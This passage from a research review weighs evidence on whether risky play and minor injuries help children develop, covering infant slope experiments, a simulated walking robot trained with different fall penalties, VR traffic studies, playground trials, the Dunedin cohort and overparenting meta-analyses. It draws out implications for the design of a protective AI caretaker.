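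The infants also learned other ways down through experience. When the 18-month-olds didn't walk, they often sat and scooted or backed down feet first. No mother suggested this. Most said only things like "come on" or "no, stop".

The mothers' warnings might have worked better if they had depended on the danger. The researchers had told the mothers to ignore the height of the drop, so the mothers discouraged their infants just as firmly at 1 centimetre as at 90. These warnings gave the infants no information about the danger, and an infant who ignored one at a low step lost nothing. A caretaker that warned only about real dangers might do better than the mothers did, but one that tried to prevent every bruise would have the same problem, because its warnings before a stumble and before a serious fall would sound much the same.

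The experimenter caught infants much as the mechanical arm on the climbing frame does, so they may have come to rely on being caught. Karasik and colleagues think they did not, because in earlier research infants who returned for repeated tests on slopes became more cautious over time. This is mildly reassuring about catching a child after she slips. But between sessions those infants fell on ordinary floors at home with nobody to catch them, and a child with a permanent arm beside her would not have those falls.

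Infants don't learn to recognise some dangers however much they move around. *Infant Drowning Prevention* describes an experiment by Burnay and colleagues in which 77 infants could go down a gentle 10-degree slope into water 75 centimetres deep. Sixty-two per cent went far enough for the water to reach their chins, and those with more experience of crawling or walking were no more likely to stop. At a sheer drop into water, only 30% of 102 infants fell in. The comparison is imperfect because the infants at the drop were Portuguese and those on the slope were from New Zealand. Still, crawling and walking evidently didn't teach them that deep water is dangerous when a gentle slope leads into it. Such a slope is therefore a hazard for infants, and a caretaker would have to stop them.

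The drop-off results also complicate the theory that children fear heights from the first encounter and gradually lose the fear through play. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, wariness of heights comes largely from experience of moving around. For a while after babies start to crawl, mothers notice that they would fall off a bed or staircase if nobody stopped them. In infancy, practice seems to make children warier, even if thrilling play later makes them less afraid. A caretaker that carried a baby everywhere might delay the wariness that would protect her from falls.

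### A simulated robot that fell at different prices

None of these experiments shows whether falls with minor consequences are better for learning than falls with serious ones. To find out, researchers would need the same baby to learn to walk several times, with different consequences for falling each time. Ossmy and colleagues did this with a simulated robot.

The researchers modelled the robot on the Nao, a small humanoid 57 centimetres tall and weighing 4.5 kilograms. It could already walk very slowly. Its gait depended on more than 40 settings, and the robot adjusted 24 of them during training, including the size and duration of each step, how high it lifted its feet and how far it shifted its weight from side to side. It followed routes taken from 75 infants who had wandered around a playroom. The researchers grouped the infants by how varied their walking was and joined pieces of their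 routes into five one-hour training paths.

The robot earned points for covering distance towards each destination, with extra points for getting there early. It lost points for walking past a place where it should have stopped, and for falling. In simplified form, it tried to maximise

R = T − pF

where T is the total for progress, timing and stopping, F is the number of falls, and p is the penalty for each fall. The standard penalty in earlier work was 5. Ossmy and colleagues used 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 500.

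A penalty for falling can change which gait the robot adopts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cautious gait earns 100 points for progress without any falls, and a bolder one earns 130 but falls four times. With a penalty of 5 points per fall, the bold gait still scores higher, at 110. With a penalty of 10, it scores only 90, so the robot would stay with the cautious gait, even if a few more adjustments would have made the bold one both fast and stable.

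Each robot trained on one of five paths with one of five penalties, then took an hour-long walking test on one of the same five paths. Some walked the path they had trained on, and others walked an unfamiliar one. There were 100 runs for each combination of training path, penalty and test path, or 12,500 in total.

Robots trained with no penalty for falling walked the farthest and improved the most, on both familiar and unfamiliar paths. Those trained with a penalty of 500 did worst. The advantage of a lower penalty was usually larger on unfamiliar paths, which suggests that high penalties particularly hindered flexible walking. The robots trained with no penalty also scored best on how well they walked, even though the final score deducted the standard 5 points per fall for every robot.

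The differences were consistent but apparently small. The reported statistics for distance on familiar paths imply that the penalty accounted for a little over 1% of the variation between runs, and the rest came mostly from chance. With so many runs, even a modest effect is easy to detect. The simulation supports keeping the penalty for falling low, but it gives no reason to think that a slightly higher one would ruin a child's ability to walk.

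Even with a penalty of zero, the robot lost time getting up after a fall and so earned fewer points for distance. It could therefore still learn that a gait that kept making it fall was a bad one. Similarly, a toddler who falls on a soft floor isn't hurt but takes longer to reach the toy.

The results count against the strong form of the claim about minor harm, that pain itself helps children learn. If a small penalty made falls more instructive, training with a penalty of 2.5 or 5 should have produced better results than training with none, but neither did. However, a simulated penalty isn't pain. Ossmy and colleagues suggest that falls with minor consequences keep infants motivated to practise, but the robot couldn't become discouraged, and its training continued whatever happened. Pain could be worse for a child's learning than the penalty was for the robot's if it discourages her from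 practising, or more useful if it makes her pay attention.

The simulation also didn't test the protection a caretaker might provide. Every robot could fall, and no group had a machine that caught it or kept it upright. The results therefore support making errors less harmful, as a rubber surface does, but don't directly support preventing them. Researchers could study the effect of a mechanical arm by adding one to the simulation, then removing it and seeing how well the robots walked.

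A penalty of zero would also not be sensible everywhere. The robot walked on a flat field where no fall could damage it. In a world with balconies, a robot that received no penalty for any fall would have little incentive to treat a fall from one as worse than a stumble. Ossmy and colleagues call for research in which the penalty changes during training, and they limit their conclusion to basic skills that need great flexibility, such as walking and talking. They contrast these skills with mathematics, where teachers routinely point out errors.

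### Bolder children in virtual traffic

Experiments on older children test whether those who take risks in play are safer elsewhere, which is closer to what worries parents. Mariana Brussoni of the University of British Columbia, Ellen Sandseter and their colleagues published a virtual-reality study of this in 2026. *Risky play helps children develop real-world safety skills* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study in detail. It included 424 children aged 7 to 11, 361 from Norway and 63 from Canada.

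The children first spent three minutes wearing headsets on a virtual playground of balance beams and freestanding pillars, up to 1.5 metres high. The researchers scored each child's willingness to take risks by how fast the child moved, how long they spent on the most dangerous high sections and how often they stepped onto the pillars. Twenty-one per cent of the children fell, and each extra point on the score raised the odds of a fall by 78%. A child with a 21% chance of falling would therefore have about a 32% chance with a score one point higher.

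The same children then crossed a virtual bicycle path and a street, six times in all. The vehicles moved at five metres per second, about as fast as an ordinary cyclist. Traffic was heavy at first and thinned out the longer a child waited. Children spent an average of 107 seconds in total deciding when to go. The boldest child on the playground would spend about 68 seconds less than the most cautious, or roughly 11 seconds less per crossing. Bolder children had no more collisions or near-misses, which the researchers defined as crossing within 0.8 seconds of a vehicle.

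This is better evidence of skill than speed alone would be. Because the traffic thinned out over time, children who crossed early probably faced heavier traffic than those who waited, and they should have been hit more often if they were simply reckless. The bold children had no more collisions than the others, but they were not necessarily safe, since only 27% of all the children got through the six crossings without a collision or near-miss. Each child also had just one trial at each level of difficulty, so the study may have missed a modest increase in danger.

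Other results from the same project are less favourable to boldness. In *Age, sex, sensation-seeking, and road-crossing*, Schwebel, Sando and colleagues (2024) tested 405 Norwegian children aged 7 to 10 on virtual street crossings. Many of the same children probably took part in both studies. Boys, and children who described themselves as seeking thrills and intensity, crossed more dangerously. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Sensation seeking and gender*, found that boys high in sensation seeking judged road crossings least accurately and took the most risks.

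The conflict may arise because Schwebel and colleagues asked children what they liked, while the 2026 study scored what they did on beams and pillars. A child may move quickly along a beam because she likes the thrill or because she has good balance, and good balance might go with better judgement in traffic. If so, the playground score combines a trait that makes children less safe with one that makes them safer, and their effects could roughly cancel out. Researchers could check this by comparing children who have equal balance but differ in how much they like thrills.

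Speed might also depend mainly on temperament. In *Children's Decisions About How to Negotiate a Virtual Reality Stepping Stones Task*, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) had 393 children cross a simulated river on rocks. Boys and thrill-seekers crossed faster. A child who does everything quickly would look bold on the playground and decisive at the kerb, even if climbing had taught her nothing about traffic.

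The researchers draw a stronger conclusion. UBC's press statement, *Kids who take risks at play make faster, smarter decisions in traffic*, treats the falls on the virtual playground as showing that falling and trying again teaches children their limits. In Queen Maud University College's statement of the same title (2026), Sandseter interprets the results as evidence that children learn to judge and handle risk by playing, even when they fail. But the study measured boldness on one virtual playground. It didn't measure how much risky play children had done before or how often they had been hurt, and it didn't assign anyone to play differently, so it can't show that play caused the skill. Confident, well-coordinated children may enjoy climbing and also be good at crossing streets, and children used to virtual-reality games may have had an advantage in both tasks.

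The comparison between countries is also inconclusive. Norwegian children were bolder than Canadian ones, as expected from their freer upbringing, but the Canadians all came from one school known for encouraging risky play outdoors. This made them unusual for Canada, so the typical difference between the countries may be larger.

Sandseter and colleagues planned to use parents' reports of past experience, which would offer a more direct test, but judging by their titles, none of the project's papers listed by mid-2026 compares these reports with performance in traffic. A much smaller pilot with 19 children, VanSkiver's (2019) *Parents' Tolerance of Risk in Play and Parents' Country of Birth*, found that parents' tolerance of risky play predicted how their children did in virtual traffic. It too measured what parents would accept rather than what the children had done.

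Brussoni advises parents to count to 17 before saying "be careful", to give themselves time to get over their first fright. A machine has no fright, but a delay would also give the child time to act. On the virtual river, the average child spent 7.8 seconds looking at the rocks and 18.7 seconds crossing them. A caretaker that waited 17 seconds would let that child choose her own route and get about halfway across before it spoke. The same delay would be much too long for a toddler on a slope into deep water.

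## Play trials and long-term studies of children

Laboratory experiments can show what a child does at the edge of a drop, but a caretaker might look after her for years. Researchers have studied the effects of riskier play over months and years by changing playgrounds, surveying families and following children into adulthood. In October 2026, Ramsden and colleagues published a review of 74 studies of outdoor risky play in children aged 3 to 12. Risky play was mostly associated with better health, mood and social skills, but the effects were consistently small and the evidence was of low to moderate quality.

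Only four of the purely quantitative studies were of high quality. Only five papers reported randomised trials, and these covered just three trials, because the Australian and New Zealand teams each published two papers on one trial. The interview and observation studies were better done and their results were more consistently favourable, but they rely heavily on the impressions of parents, teachers and observers.

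Only two of the quantitative papers measured risk competence or injuries, the outcomes that matter most for a protective AI caretaker. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that minor injuries may build risk competence, which may prevent serious injuries, but nobody has tested that whole sequence. They call for more research on scrapes and bruises, and on how preventing all play injuries would affect children's development.

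An earlier review, *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* (Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues, 2015), was more confident. It covered only 21 papers but concluded that the findings supported promoting risky play. It also described a dispute among injury-prevention specialists. Some wanted to prevent every injury, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will be serious. Others accepted minor injuries as an unavoidable side effect of an active life, but by the review's account, even they did not argue that children learn from such injuries.

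### How the 2026 review counts its evidence

Ramsden and colleagues combined the results by counting votes, because the studies measured things too different to average. For each paper, they counted how many statistical tests of a link between risky play and a type of health outcome were significantly favourable and how many were significantly unfavourable. Based on the balance, they recorded the paper as positive, negative or inconsistent on that outcome.

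This method ignores the sizes of effects and studies, so a paper on 30 children counts as much as one on thousands. It can also miss a real benefit. Suppose that risky play helps slightly, and that each of ten small studies has a 30% chance of detecting the benefit. On average, three studies would find a benefit and seven would not, so the count would make the evidence look mixed.

The review's overall grades can make the evidence look stronger than it is. When quantitative and interview studies agreed on the direction of an effect, Ramsden and colleagues graded the combined evidence "high", even if neither kind was strong. They gave this grade to the evidence on how riskier playgrounds affect mental health, based on many interview studies and only two quantitative papers, one of which covered 45 children.

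Ramsden and colleagues graded the evidence on injuries as weakly favourable, even though the only quantitative study found that more varied risky play was associated with more injuries. They did so because a single study was insufficient under their rules and the interviews mostly described few or minor injuries. A designer who read only the summary table might wrongly conclude that researchers had measured a fall in injuries.

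### Practising risk in a Belgian school

*Risky-Play at School* (Lavrysen, Bertrands and colleagues, 2017) came closest to testing whether practice with risk improves children's judgement. For three months at one Belgian school, a class of four-year-olds and a class of six-year-olds spent about two hours a week on risky activities, including heights, speed, tools and rough-and-tumble play. Two other classes of the same ages had their normal lessons. The analysis covered 76 children.

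To measure risk perception, the researchers showed each child two versions of a picture that alternated on a screen, with a blank grey field shown between them to make changes harder to spot. Some changes made the scene more dangerous, and others did not affect safety. A child who is alert to danger should find the dangerous changes faster.

All the children improved with practice, and their average time fell from about 8.8 seconds to 4.6. The four-year-olds who had done the risky activities improved more than those who hadn't, particularly on the dangerous changes. The six-year-olds showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they were already quick. But the six-year-olds pressed the button themselves, while an adult assistant pressed it for the four-year-olds, so the benefit appeared only in the group whose times partly depended on an adult's reactions.

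Two independent observers rated videos of children experimenting with wheeled boards on slopes and found no significant difference in behaviour between the groups. They rated only 27 children, so they could easily have missed a modest change. Teachers reported larger gains in self-esteem and concentration among the children who had done the risky activities, but the teachers had led some of those activities themselves and may have expected an improvement.

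Comparing whole classes was another weakness. There was only one class of each kind at each age, so the effect of a better teacher or a calmer group of children could be mistaken for an effect of risky play. Lavrysen and colleagues also cite a much larger, three-year German study of 416 children in 15 schools. Half the children did extra movement activities, but the two halves did not differ significantly in risk competence afterwards. One explanation is that a single teacher in each school was responsible for both groups, so the ideas may have spread to the comparison group.

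Even if the gain on the picture test is real, it concerns only how children assess risk, not their willingness to take risks or how they handle them. Lavrysen and colleagues also did not report whether any child got hurt during the three months, so the experiment cannot show whether bumps and grazes contributed to the gain.

### Randomised trials on school playgrounds

Randomly assigning many schools controls better for differences between teachers. HealthDay's *More risks on school playgrounds linked to happier children* (2017) describes a two-year trial by Victoria Farmer's team at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Eight schools made their playgrounds riskier, while eight others left theirs unchanged. Questionnaires about bullying were answered by 840 children, 635 parents and 90 teachers. According to a statement from the University of Otago (2017), the schools with riskier playgrounds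 brought in loose parts for building and gave children chances to use bikes and skateboards. The researchers also encouraged these schools to allow tree climbing, rough-and-tumble play and going outside on rainy days.

The trial was less informative than a sample of 840 suggests, because children at the same school share teachers, friends and a playground. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of children by

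D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of children per school and ρ is how alike schoolmates are on the outcome, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. The trial had about 52 children per school. If ρ were only 0.02, D would be about 2, and the trial would be about as informative as one with 410 unconnected children.

*A Systematic Review of Research into the Impact of Loose Parts Play* gives the children's answers in more detail. An odds ratio above 1 means the answer was more common at the schools with riskier playgrounds.

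| Children's answers | When | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy at school | 2 years | 1.64 | 1.20 to 2.25 |
| Playing with more children | 1 year | 1.66 | 1.29 to 2.15 |
| Playing with others | 2 years | 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.70 |
| Pushed or shoved | 2 years | 1.33 | 1.03 to 1.71 |
| Telling a teacher about bullying | 2 years | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.92 |

If 30% of children at the ordinary schools had been pushed, an odds ratio of 1.33 would mean about 36% at the riskier ones. The gain in happiness appeared only after two years. It may have taken that long to develop, but chance is also a plausible explanation, because the researchers tested each question separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. Also after two years, children at the riskier schools were less likely to say they liked their classmates, and more of their teachers reported seeing children excluded.

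The extra pushing is hard to interpret. It may reflect rougher play that the children enjoyed, and children who didn't tell a teacher may have become more resilient. But a child may also keep quiet because she thinks the school now tolerates shoving. The questionnaires don't show which explanation is right, and an AI caretaker that relied on children's complaints to detect bullying would have the same difficulty.

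Children's and parents' answers do not support the University of Otago's announcement that children felt less bullied. Children reported similar levels of verbal bullying and exclusion in both groups. Parents at the riskier schools were more likely to say that their child had been bullied, but the difference was not significant. School staff had a much more positive impression. One principal said in an interview that the school needed fewer teachers on duty because there was less bullying and conflict.

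Bullying and happiness were also secondary outcomes. The trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR) lists physical activity and excessive weight gain as primary outcomes. Ramsden and colleagues classify the trial's effect on activity as unfavourable, but note that the motion sensors don't properly register climbing, lifting or carrying. The paper on the primary outcomes, *The effect of increasing risk and challenge in the school playground* (Farmer, Williams and colleagues, 2017), has a score of 6 out of 10 in the trial database PEDro. It lost points partly because the children and staff knew which schools had changed and follow-up was incomplete.

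*The Sydney Playground Project* (Bundy, Naughton and colleagues, 2011) describes a smaller trial of a similar idea. The researchers planned to recruit 12 schools and randomly choose 18 children aged 5 to 7 from each. Half of the schools would put materials with no obvious play value on the playground for 13 weeks, and their parents and teachers would attend sessions on the benefits of letting children do things with uncertain outcomes. Eventually, 221 children took part. Their physical activity increased, but the trial found no significant effect on social skills or the number of playmates, although teachers again thought that behaviour had improved.

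Only one incident in the Sydney trial needed medical attention, which was no more than usual. This is reassuring about serious harm, but such injuries are so rare that a 13-week trial could hardly detect a change in them. The schools received new materials and the adults received training, so the trial can't show which made children more active. This matters for an AI caretaker because tyres and crates would do little for a child whose AI kept telling her to put them down.

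The third trial, by Branje and colleagues (2021), gave preschoolers in Nova Scotia loose parts to play with outdoors. Ramsden and colleagues report that the loose parts did not improve basic movement skills among the 197 children, who were aged three to five. In interviews, educators at the same centres described better balance and coordination. As in the other two trials, the adults reported benefits that the measurements did not confirm. They may have noticed something the tests missed, but they also knew that the new materials were supposed to help.

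None of the three trials reported whether children recovered better from minor hurts. The closest observation comes from an Australian pilot with 12 children and nine teachers, which Ramsden and colleagues also reviewed. Once the playground had loose parts, children who fell over were more likely to get up and carry on playing than to cry. This could be resilience, or the children may have been so absorbed in play that a bumped knee bothered them less. A principal in the New Zealand trial said that after a tyre knocked one child over, the others watched out for tyres. If that account is accurate, those children learned from the fall without being hurt themselves.

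### Surveys of injuries and mental health

The other quantitative paper on injuries or risk competence is Cho and colleagues' (2023) survey of 862 children aged three to five. Ramsden and colleagues report that children who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, but more varied play made little difference to injuries among children with high self-control.

A child who climbs, races and whittles can be expected to have more injuries than one who only climbs, because she has more ways to hurt herself. To judge whether she manages risk badly, a designer would need to know how many injuries she has per hour of play and how serious they are. A caretaker that simply minimised injuries would discourage varied play for every child, including those for whom it adds little danger.

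In the survey, children who spent more time playing in nature also had more self-control. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't show whether the play builds self-control or adults merely allow self-controlled children to play in the woods more. If the play builds self-control, a caretaker that let only children with good self-control play freely would hold back those who most needed the practice. The restricted children would lose less if the link only reflects whom adults allow to play.

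Dodd and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 families with children aged 5 to 11 about adventurous play and mental health. Children who played more adventurously had fewer signs of anxiety and low mood, and more positive emotions, but some of these links appeared only in lower-income families. Perhaps better-off children have other sources of challenge, such as clubs and trips, so free play makes less difference to them. But differences between subgroups often arise by chance, so this one needs replication. Dodd and Lester also warned that anxious children may avoid adventurous play.

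Roaming without an adult has a less consistent relationship with mood. In a Canadian study by Larouche and colleagues (2024), with parents of 2,291 children aged seven to ten, children who could go further from home were less distressed, but permission to do things like cross roads alone was unrelated to distress. In Hong Kong, Leung and Loo (2017) found that children with permission to cross roads alone were less happy. Leung and Loo thought the children wanted company, because the children liked walking but were less happy travelling to school without an adult. Being unsupervised evidently isn't the same as having a satisfying challenge, and a child may want company without wanting anyone to intervene.

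Rough-and-tumble play has the least favourable results. All 12 studies that examined it tended to link it with more aggression, although the details were inconsistent. In two of them, the link was significant only for children whose classmates rejected them. The 2015 review found no general link with aggression. Most of the research is old and of low quality, and Ramsden and colleagues suspect that early observers mistook play fights for real ones, because they weren't recording the gestures and sounds children use to show they are willing. An AI caretaker watching two boys wrestle could make the same mistake.

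### Falls and fear in the Dunedin cohort

The Dunedin study has followed about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Poulton, Davies and colleagues (1998) used its data in *Evidence for a non-associative model* to test whether a bad fall in childhood leaves a lasting fear of heights. When the children were three, five, seven and nine, parents reported falls that had needed medical attention. The researchers counted only those that caused a fracture, dislocation, cut or head injury. They then compared these reports with what the participants said about heights at 11 and 18.

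| Age at serious fall | Fear measured | Afraid, among those who fell | Afraid, among the others | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 | At 11 | 2 of 49 (4.1%) | 50 of 703 (7.1%) | 0.57 |
| Before 5 | At 18 | 4 of 55 (7.3%) | 95 of 820 (11.6%) | 0.51 |
| Before 5 | At 18, severe only | 4 of 55 (7.3%) | 49 of 820 (6.0%) | 0.57 |
| 5 to 9 | At 11 | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 48 of 713 (6.7%) | 0.78 |
| 5 to 9 | At 18 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 102 of 789 (12.9%) | 0.01 |
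| 5 to 9 | At 18, severe only | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 56 of 789 (7.1%) | 0.17 |

The fifth row is striking. If the 60 children who fell between five and nine had been as likely as the others to fear heights at 18, about eight would have done so, but only one did. Poulton and colleagues suggest that falling and getting hurt may have inoculated some children against the fear. If they are right, this would be remarkable support for the strong form of the claim about minor harm.

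But they also offer the opposite explanation, that fearlessness led to the falls, and Sandseter and Kennair acknowledge this too. A third possibility is that the benefit came from climbing rather than falling. Children who fell at seven had probably climbed safely many times already, and that experience may have kept the fall from making them afraid of heights. The cohort data can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody measured fear of heights before the falls.

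Neither of the main explanations accounts for the fourth row. If falls had protected the children against a fear of heights, or if the children who fell had been fearless all along, they should have been less afraid at 11 as well, but they weren't. The two measures don't capture a single stable trait. Of the 94 people who answered at both ages and feared heights at 18, 76 had not been afraid at 11. The interviewers also asked different questions at the two ages, and at 11 they counted children as afraid even if they were only sometimes afraid.

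The difference also depends on only about seven people, and it isn't statistically significant when the comparison includes only severe fear, which upset people, made them panic near heights or interfered with their lives. The table contains six comparisons, so there is up to a 6% chance that at least one would reach a P-value of 0.01 by luck.

The falls in this study were serious harm, since all of them needed medical attention. A caretaker ought to prevent a skull fracture even if the child would be less afraid of heights afterwards. As in the adversity survey by Seery and colleagues, the comparison group presumably had the usual grazes and bruises, so the study has no group of children who were never hurt.

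In this cohort, people who had had a serious fall were no more likely to fear heights than anyone else, and none of them had a phobia of heights at 18. This weakens one argument for strict protection, which some parents and perhaps some designers may hold: that a bad fall will leave a child frightened for life. Because so few people in the cohort had serious falls, the study could have missed a small harmful effect, but not a common one.

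The same pattern appears with water. Poulton, Menzies and colleagues (1999), in *Water trauma and swimming experiences up to age 9*, found that 3 of the 90 children who had got into difficulties and needed rescuing feared water at 18, compared with 40 of 785 others. The difference was not significant. The rescued children had made a mistake, and someone had stepped in before it became a disaster, as a well-designed caretaker would. The cohort offers no evidence on whether being rescued every time would make children careless or dependent.

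Poulton, Waldie and colleagues (2001), in *Failure to overcome ‘innate’ fear*, turned from injuries to ordinary play. If children outgrow a natural fear of heights through safe experience, those who remained afraid should have had less of that experience. The researchers compared fearful children with the others on eight outdoor activities. Before the age of three, 49% of the children who feared heights at 11 had played on swings or bars, compared with 63% of the others. The groups did not differ in climbing trees and fences, perhaps because more than 80% of all the children had already done that. By the age of five, the groups did not differ in any activity.

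This is modest support for the idea that experience of heights reduces fear, and it doesn't involve injury. But it is one barely significant result among eight comparisons at that age, and it relies on parents' yes-or-no answers. Poulton and colleagues also list other explanations, such as having no playground nearby or a toddler already too scared to go on a swing. In the same paper, nine people who had a phobia of heights at 18 but no such fear at 11 were more easily stressed than people without simple fears. A child with that temperament might both avoid swings at two and fear heights at 18, whatever her parents let her do.

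A further analysis of the cohort counts against the idea that small troubles toughen children. In *Dishabituation processes in height fear and dental fear*, Poulton, Waldie and colleagues (2000) compared people who had no fear of heights at 11 but had one at 18 with people who were unafraid at both ages. At 15, the first group had reported an average of 6.7 sources of at least moderate stress in the past year, and the second group 5.7. The stresses were mostly minor harms, such as unfinished homework, arguments with friends and feeling left out. If these had toughened the teenagers, the group that became afraid should have reported fewer of them. But teenagers who are prone to anxiety may also remember more things as stressful, so the minor troubles may not have caused the fear.

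### Separating the hurt from the play

The playground trials added risk to schools where children were already running, falling and getting grazed. A protective AI caretaker would do the reverse. Let B(x) be how well children develop with an amount x of risky play. The trials estimate the first of these differences, while a decision about the caretaker depends on the second:

B(extra) − B(ordinary)

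B(ordinary) − B(none)

Removing all risk from children's play could have a large effect even if adding some has almost none. Extra vitamin C does little for someone with a normal diet, but a diet with none causes scurvy. If risky play works in the same way, we should expect the weak results from New Zealand, Sydney and Nova Scotia, and a caretaker that removed all risk would still do damage. But we should expect the same results if risky play made no difference at any level. The trials therefore give us no basis for reassuring parents about a highly protective caretaker or warning them against one.

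Play trials are even less informative about minor harm itself. A riskier playground gives children more exposure to risk, more errors and probably more grazes at the same time, so even a large benefit wouldn't show which of these produced it. Comparing children within a trial by their number of grazes wouldn't solve this, because those with the most grazes would be the ones who played hardest, balanced worst or minded pain least, and any of these traits could affect how they developed.

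A better experiment would change the ground instead of the equipment. Schools that planned to install softer surfaces under their climbing frames could receive them in random order. Researchers would record how much the children climbed, how often they fell and how often it hurt, since softer ground might encourage more climbing. They would then test how well the children judged their reach on an unfamiliar frame. If children at the two kinds of school climbed and fell about equally often, but those on harder ground judged their reach better, it would be the first good evidence that children learn something from the pain of a fall that they do not learn from falling alone.

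## Studies of overprotective parenting

Parents are more like a protective AI caretaker than playgrounds are, because parents watch a child for years and decide many times a day whether to step in. Some parents step in far more than others, and researchers have compared how their children turn out. The researchers' results are part of the public debate about why so many young people are anxious.

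### The argument over lost independence

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt blames a rise in teenage mental illness on the loss of free play and the arrival of smartphones and social media. Lenore Skenazy, the journalist who started the Free-Range Kids movement, has campaigned for years to give children more freedom. In *Decline in Independent Activity as a Cause of Decline in Children’s Mental Wellbeing* (2023), Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund make a detailed scientific case that having fewer chances to play, roam and do things without an adult in charge is a primary cause of the rise in children's mental disorders.

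In England, 86% of primary-school children had permission to walk home from school alone in 1971, 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. Over roughly the same decades, American children became more anxious. Their average score on one anxiety questionnaire rose by a standard deviation between 1956 and the late 1980s. The suicide rate among under-15s rose 3.5-fold between 1950 and 2005, and another 2.4-fold by 2020.

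The dates match only loosely, since most of the English decline in permission came before 1990 and the American suicide rate more than doubled after 2005. The comparison also combines English data on children's freedom with American data on their distress, because Gray and colleagues found no similar surveys of American parents. They acknowledge that a correlation over time doesn't prove causation. They also report that attempted suicides among school-age children are about twice as common in school weeks as in holidays. Children are freer in the holidays, but they also have no exams, and either could explain the difference.

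The best evidence on supervision from studies of overprotective parenting comes from Zurich in the early 1990s. A researcher compared five-year-olds who could play outside unsupervised with five-year-olds in economically similar neighbourhoods where traffic made this too dangerous. The children who could roam had more than twice as many friends, spent twice as long outside, and had better motor and social skills. Parents on the busy streets took their children to parks more often, but this didn't make up the difference. Children played less vigorously and took fewer risks when a parent was watching, and they had no regular group of friends at the park. Their parents also ran out of time or patience. An AI caretaker wouldn't run out of either, so it might get children outdoors for longer, even if it made their play tamer. But the study didn't assign families to streets, and those who cared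 most about free play may have chosen the quiet ones.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is the best-known critic of Haidt's book. Odgers (2024) argues in *The great rewiring* that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects of social media on mental health and found no effects, small effects or a mixture. Studies that follow young people over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, calls this explanation "reverse predictability" and contrasts it with Haidt's own.

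Odgers's criticism is about phones, so it doesn't refute the claim about lost independence. But the same objection applies to overprotection, because parents may be more protective of anxious children. Some longitudinal evidence favours Gray. In *Neighborhood Social Processes and Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms*, teenagers who felt more capable of getting around their neighbourhoods later reported fewer depressive symptoms. However, feeling capable isn't the same as having had freedom, and cheerful teenagers may feel more capable of most things.

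Gray also has a stake in the debate. He co-founded Let Grow, an organisation that promotes childhood independence, and sits on its board, according to Skenazy's blog, Free-Range Kids. This is no reason to dismiss the evidence, but the paper is a commentary that gathers support for a thesis, and a neutral review might have given more space to studies that found no effect.

### How closely parental control tracks anxiety

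Comparing families avoids the problem of matching trends across decades. In 2007, Bryce McLeod, Jeffrey Wood and John Weisz pooled 47 studies of parenting and childhood anxiety. Parenting as a whole accounted for only 4% of the variation in anxiety between children. Parental control correlated with anxiety at about 0.25, which is equivalent to about 6% of the variation. Granting autonomy, such as letting children make their own choices, accounted for 18%, though fewer studies had measured it.

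More recent meta-analyses focus on overparenting, or "helicopter parenting", in which parents solve problems and make decisions that their children could manage themselves. This is close to overprotection as defined here, but the questionnaires cover parental involvement in general, not minor injuries. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) pooled 52 articles and found a correlation of 0.14 with anxiety and 0.15 with depression. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 44 and found correlations of 0.16 and 0.20, respectively. It also found a positive correlation of 0.09 with life satisfaction, so some young people may experience overparenting as support.

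Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure can account for in the other:

share of variation = r²

A correlation of 0.16 accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in anxiety. If families were divided into a more protective half and a less protective half, and both measures followed a bell curve, about 55% of the offspring in the more protective half would have above-average anxiety, compared with 45% in the other half. The correlation is too weak to predict whether a particular child will be anxious. It gives an upper limit on what parents could change only if the relationship is causal and runs only from parenting to anxiety.

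This small correlation depends on who describes the parenting. Zhang and Ji found a correlation with anxiety of 0.16 when young people described their parents' behaviour, but only 0.01 when parents described their own. Parents may not notice, or admit, how overprotective they are. Or anxious young people may interpret ordinary concern as control, in which case their anxiety would raise the level of overprotection they report. Zhang and Ji found no significant difference between studies in which the same person reported both parenting and anxiety and studies in which different people did, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

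The people in these studies are also much older than the children an AI caretaker would usually look after. Zhang and Ji found no eligible study of children aged 12 or under, and the average age in their analysis of anxiety was 19.6. Hu and colleagues found a correlation with anxiety of 0.18 among adults and 0.11 among adolescents. If it continued to fall at younger ages, it would be very small among four-year-olds, who need more help and may not resent it. A much larger meta-analysis by Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues (2026) drew on 231 studies of intrusive parenting, but it covered only offspring aged 13 to 25.

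### Anxious children draw protection

One mother may stay beside her son at parties because he cries, while another goes home because her son runs off to play. Researchers comparing the two families would find the protected boy more anxious, even if his mother's staying had no effect on him. *The relation between child and parent anxiety and parental control* (2008) describes how control may increase a child's anxiety, and how parents may take control because they expect their child to become distressed.

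Questionnaires completed on a single day can't separate these explanations, and 92% of the studies that Zhang and Ji pooled measured everything at one time. Following families over time helps somewhat. Zhang and Ji cite research by Jiao (2022) in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting by their parents. This shows that protection can be a response to distress, though it doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction.

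Twins provide another way to test whether children influence how protective their parents are. Eley and colleagues (2010), in *Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control?*, observed 265 pairs of eight-year-old twins as they used an Etch A Sketch with their mothers. Raters scored how controlling each mother was, and the children rated their own anxiety. Children whose mothers showed extreme control were more anxious than the others.

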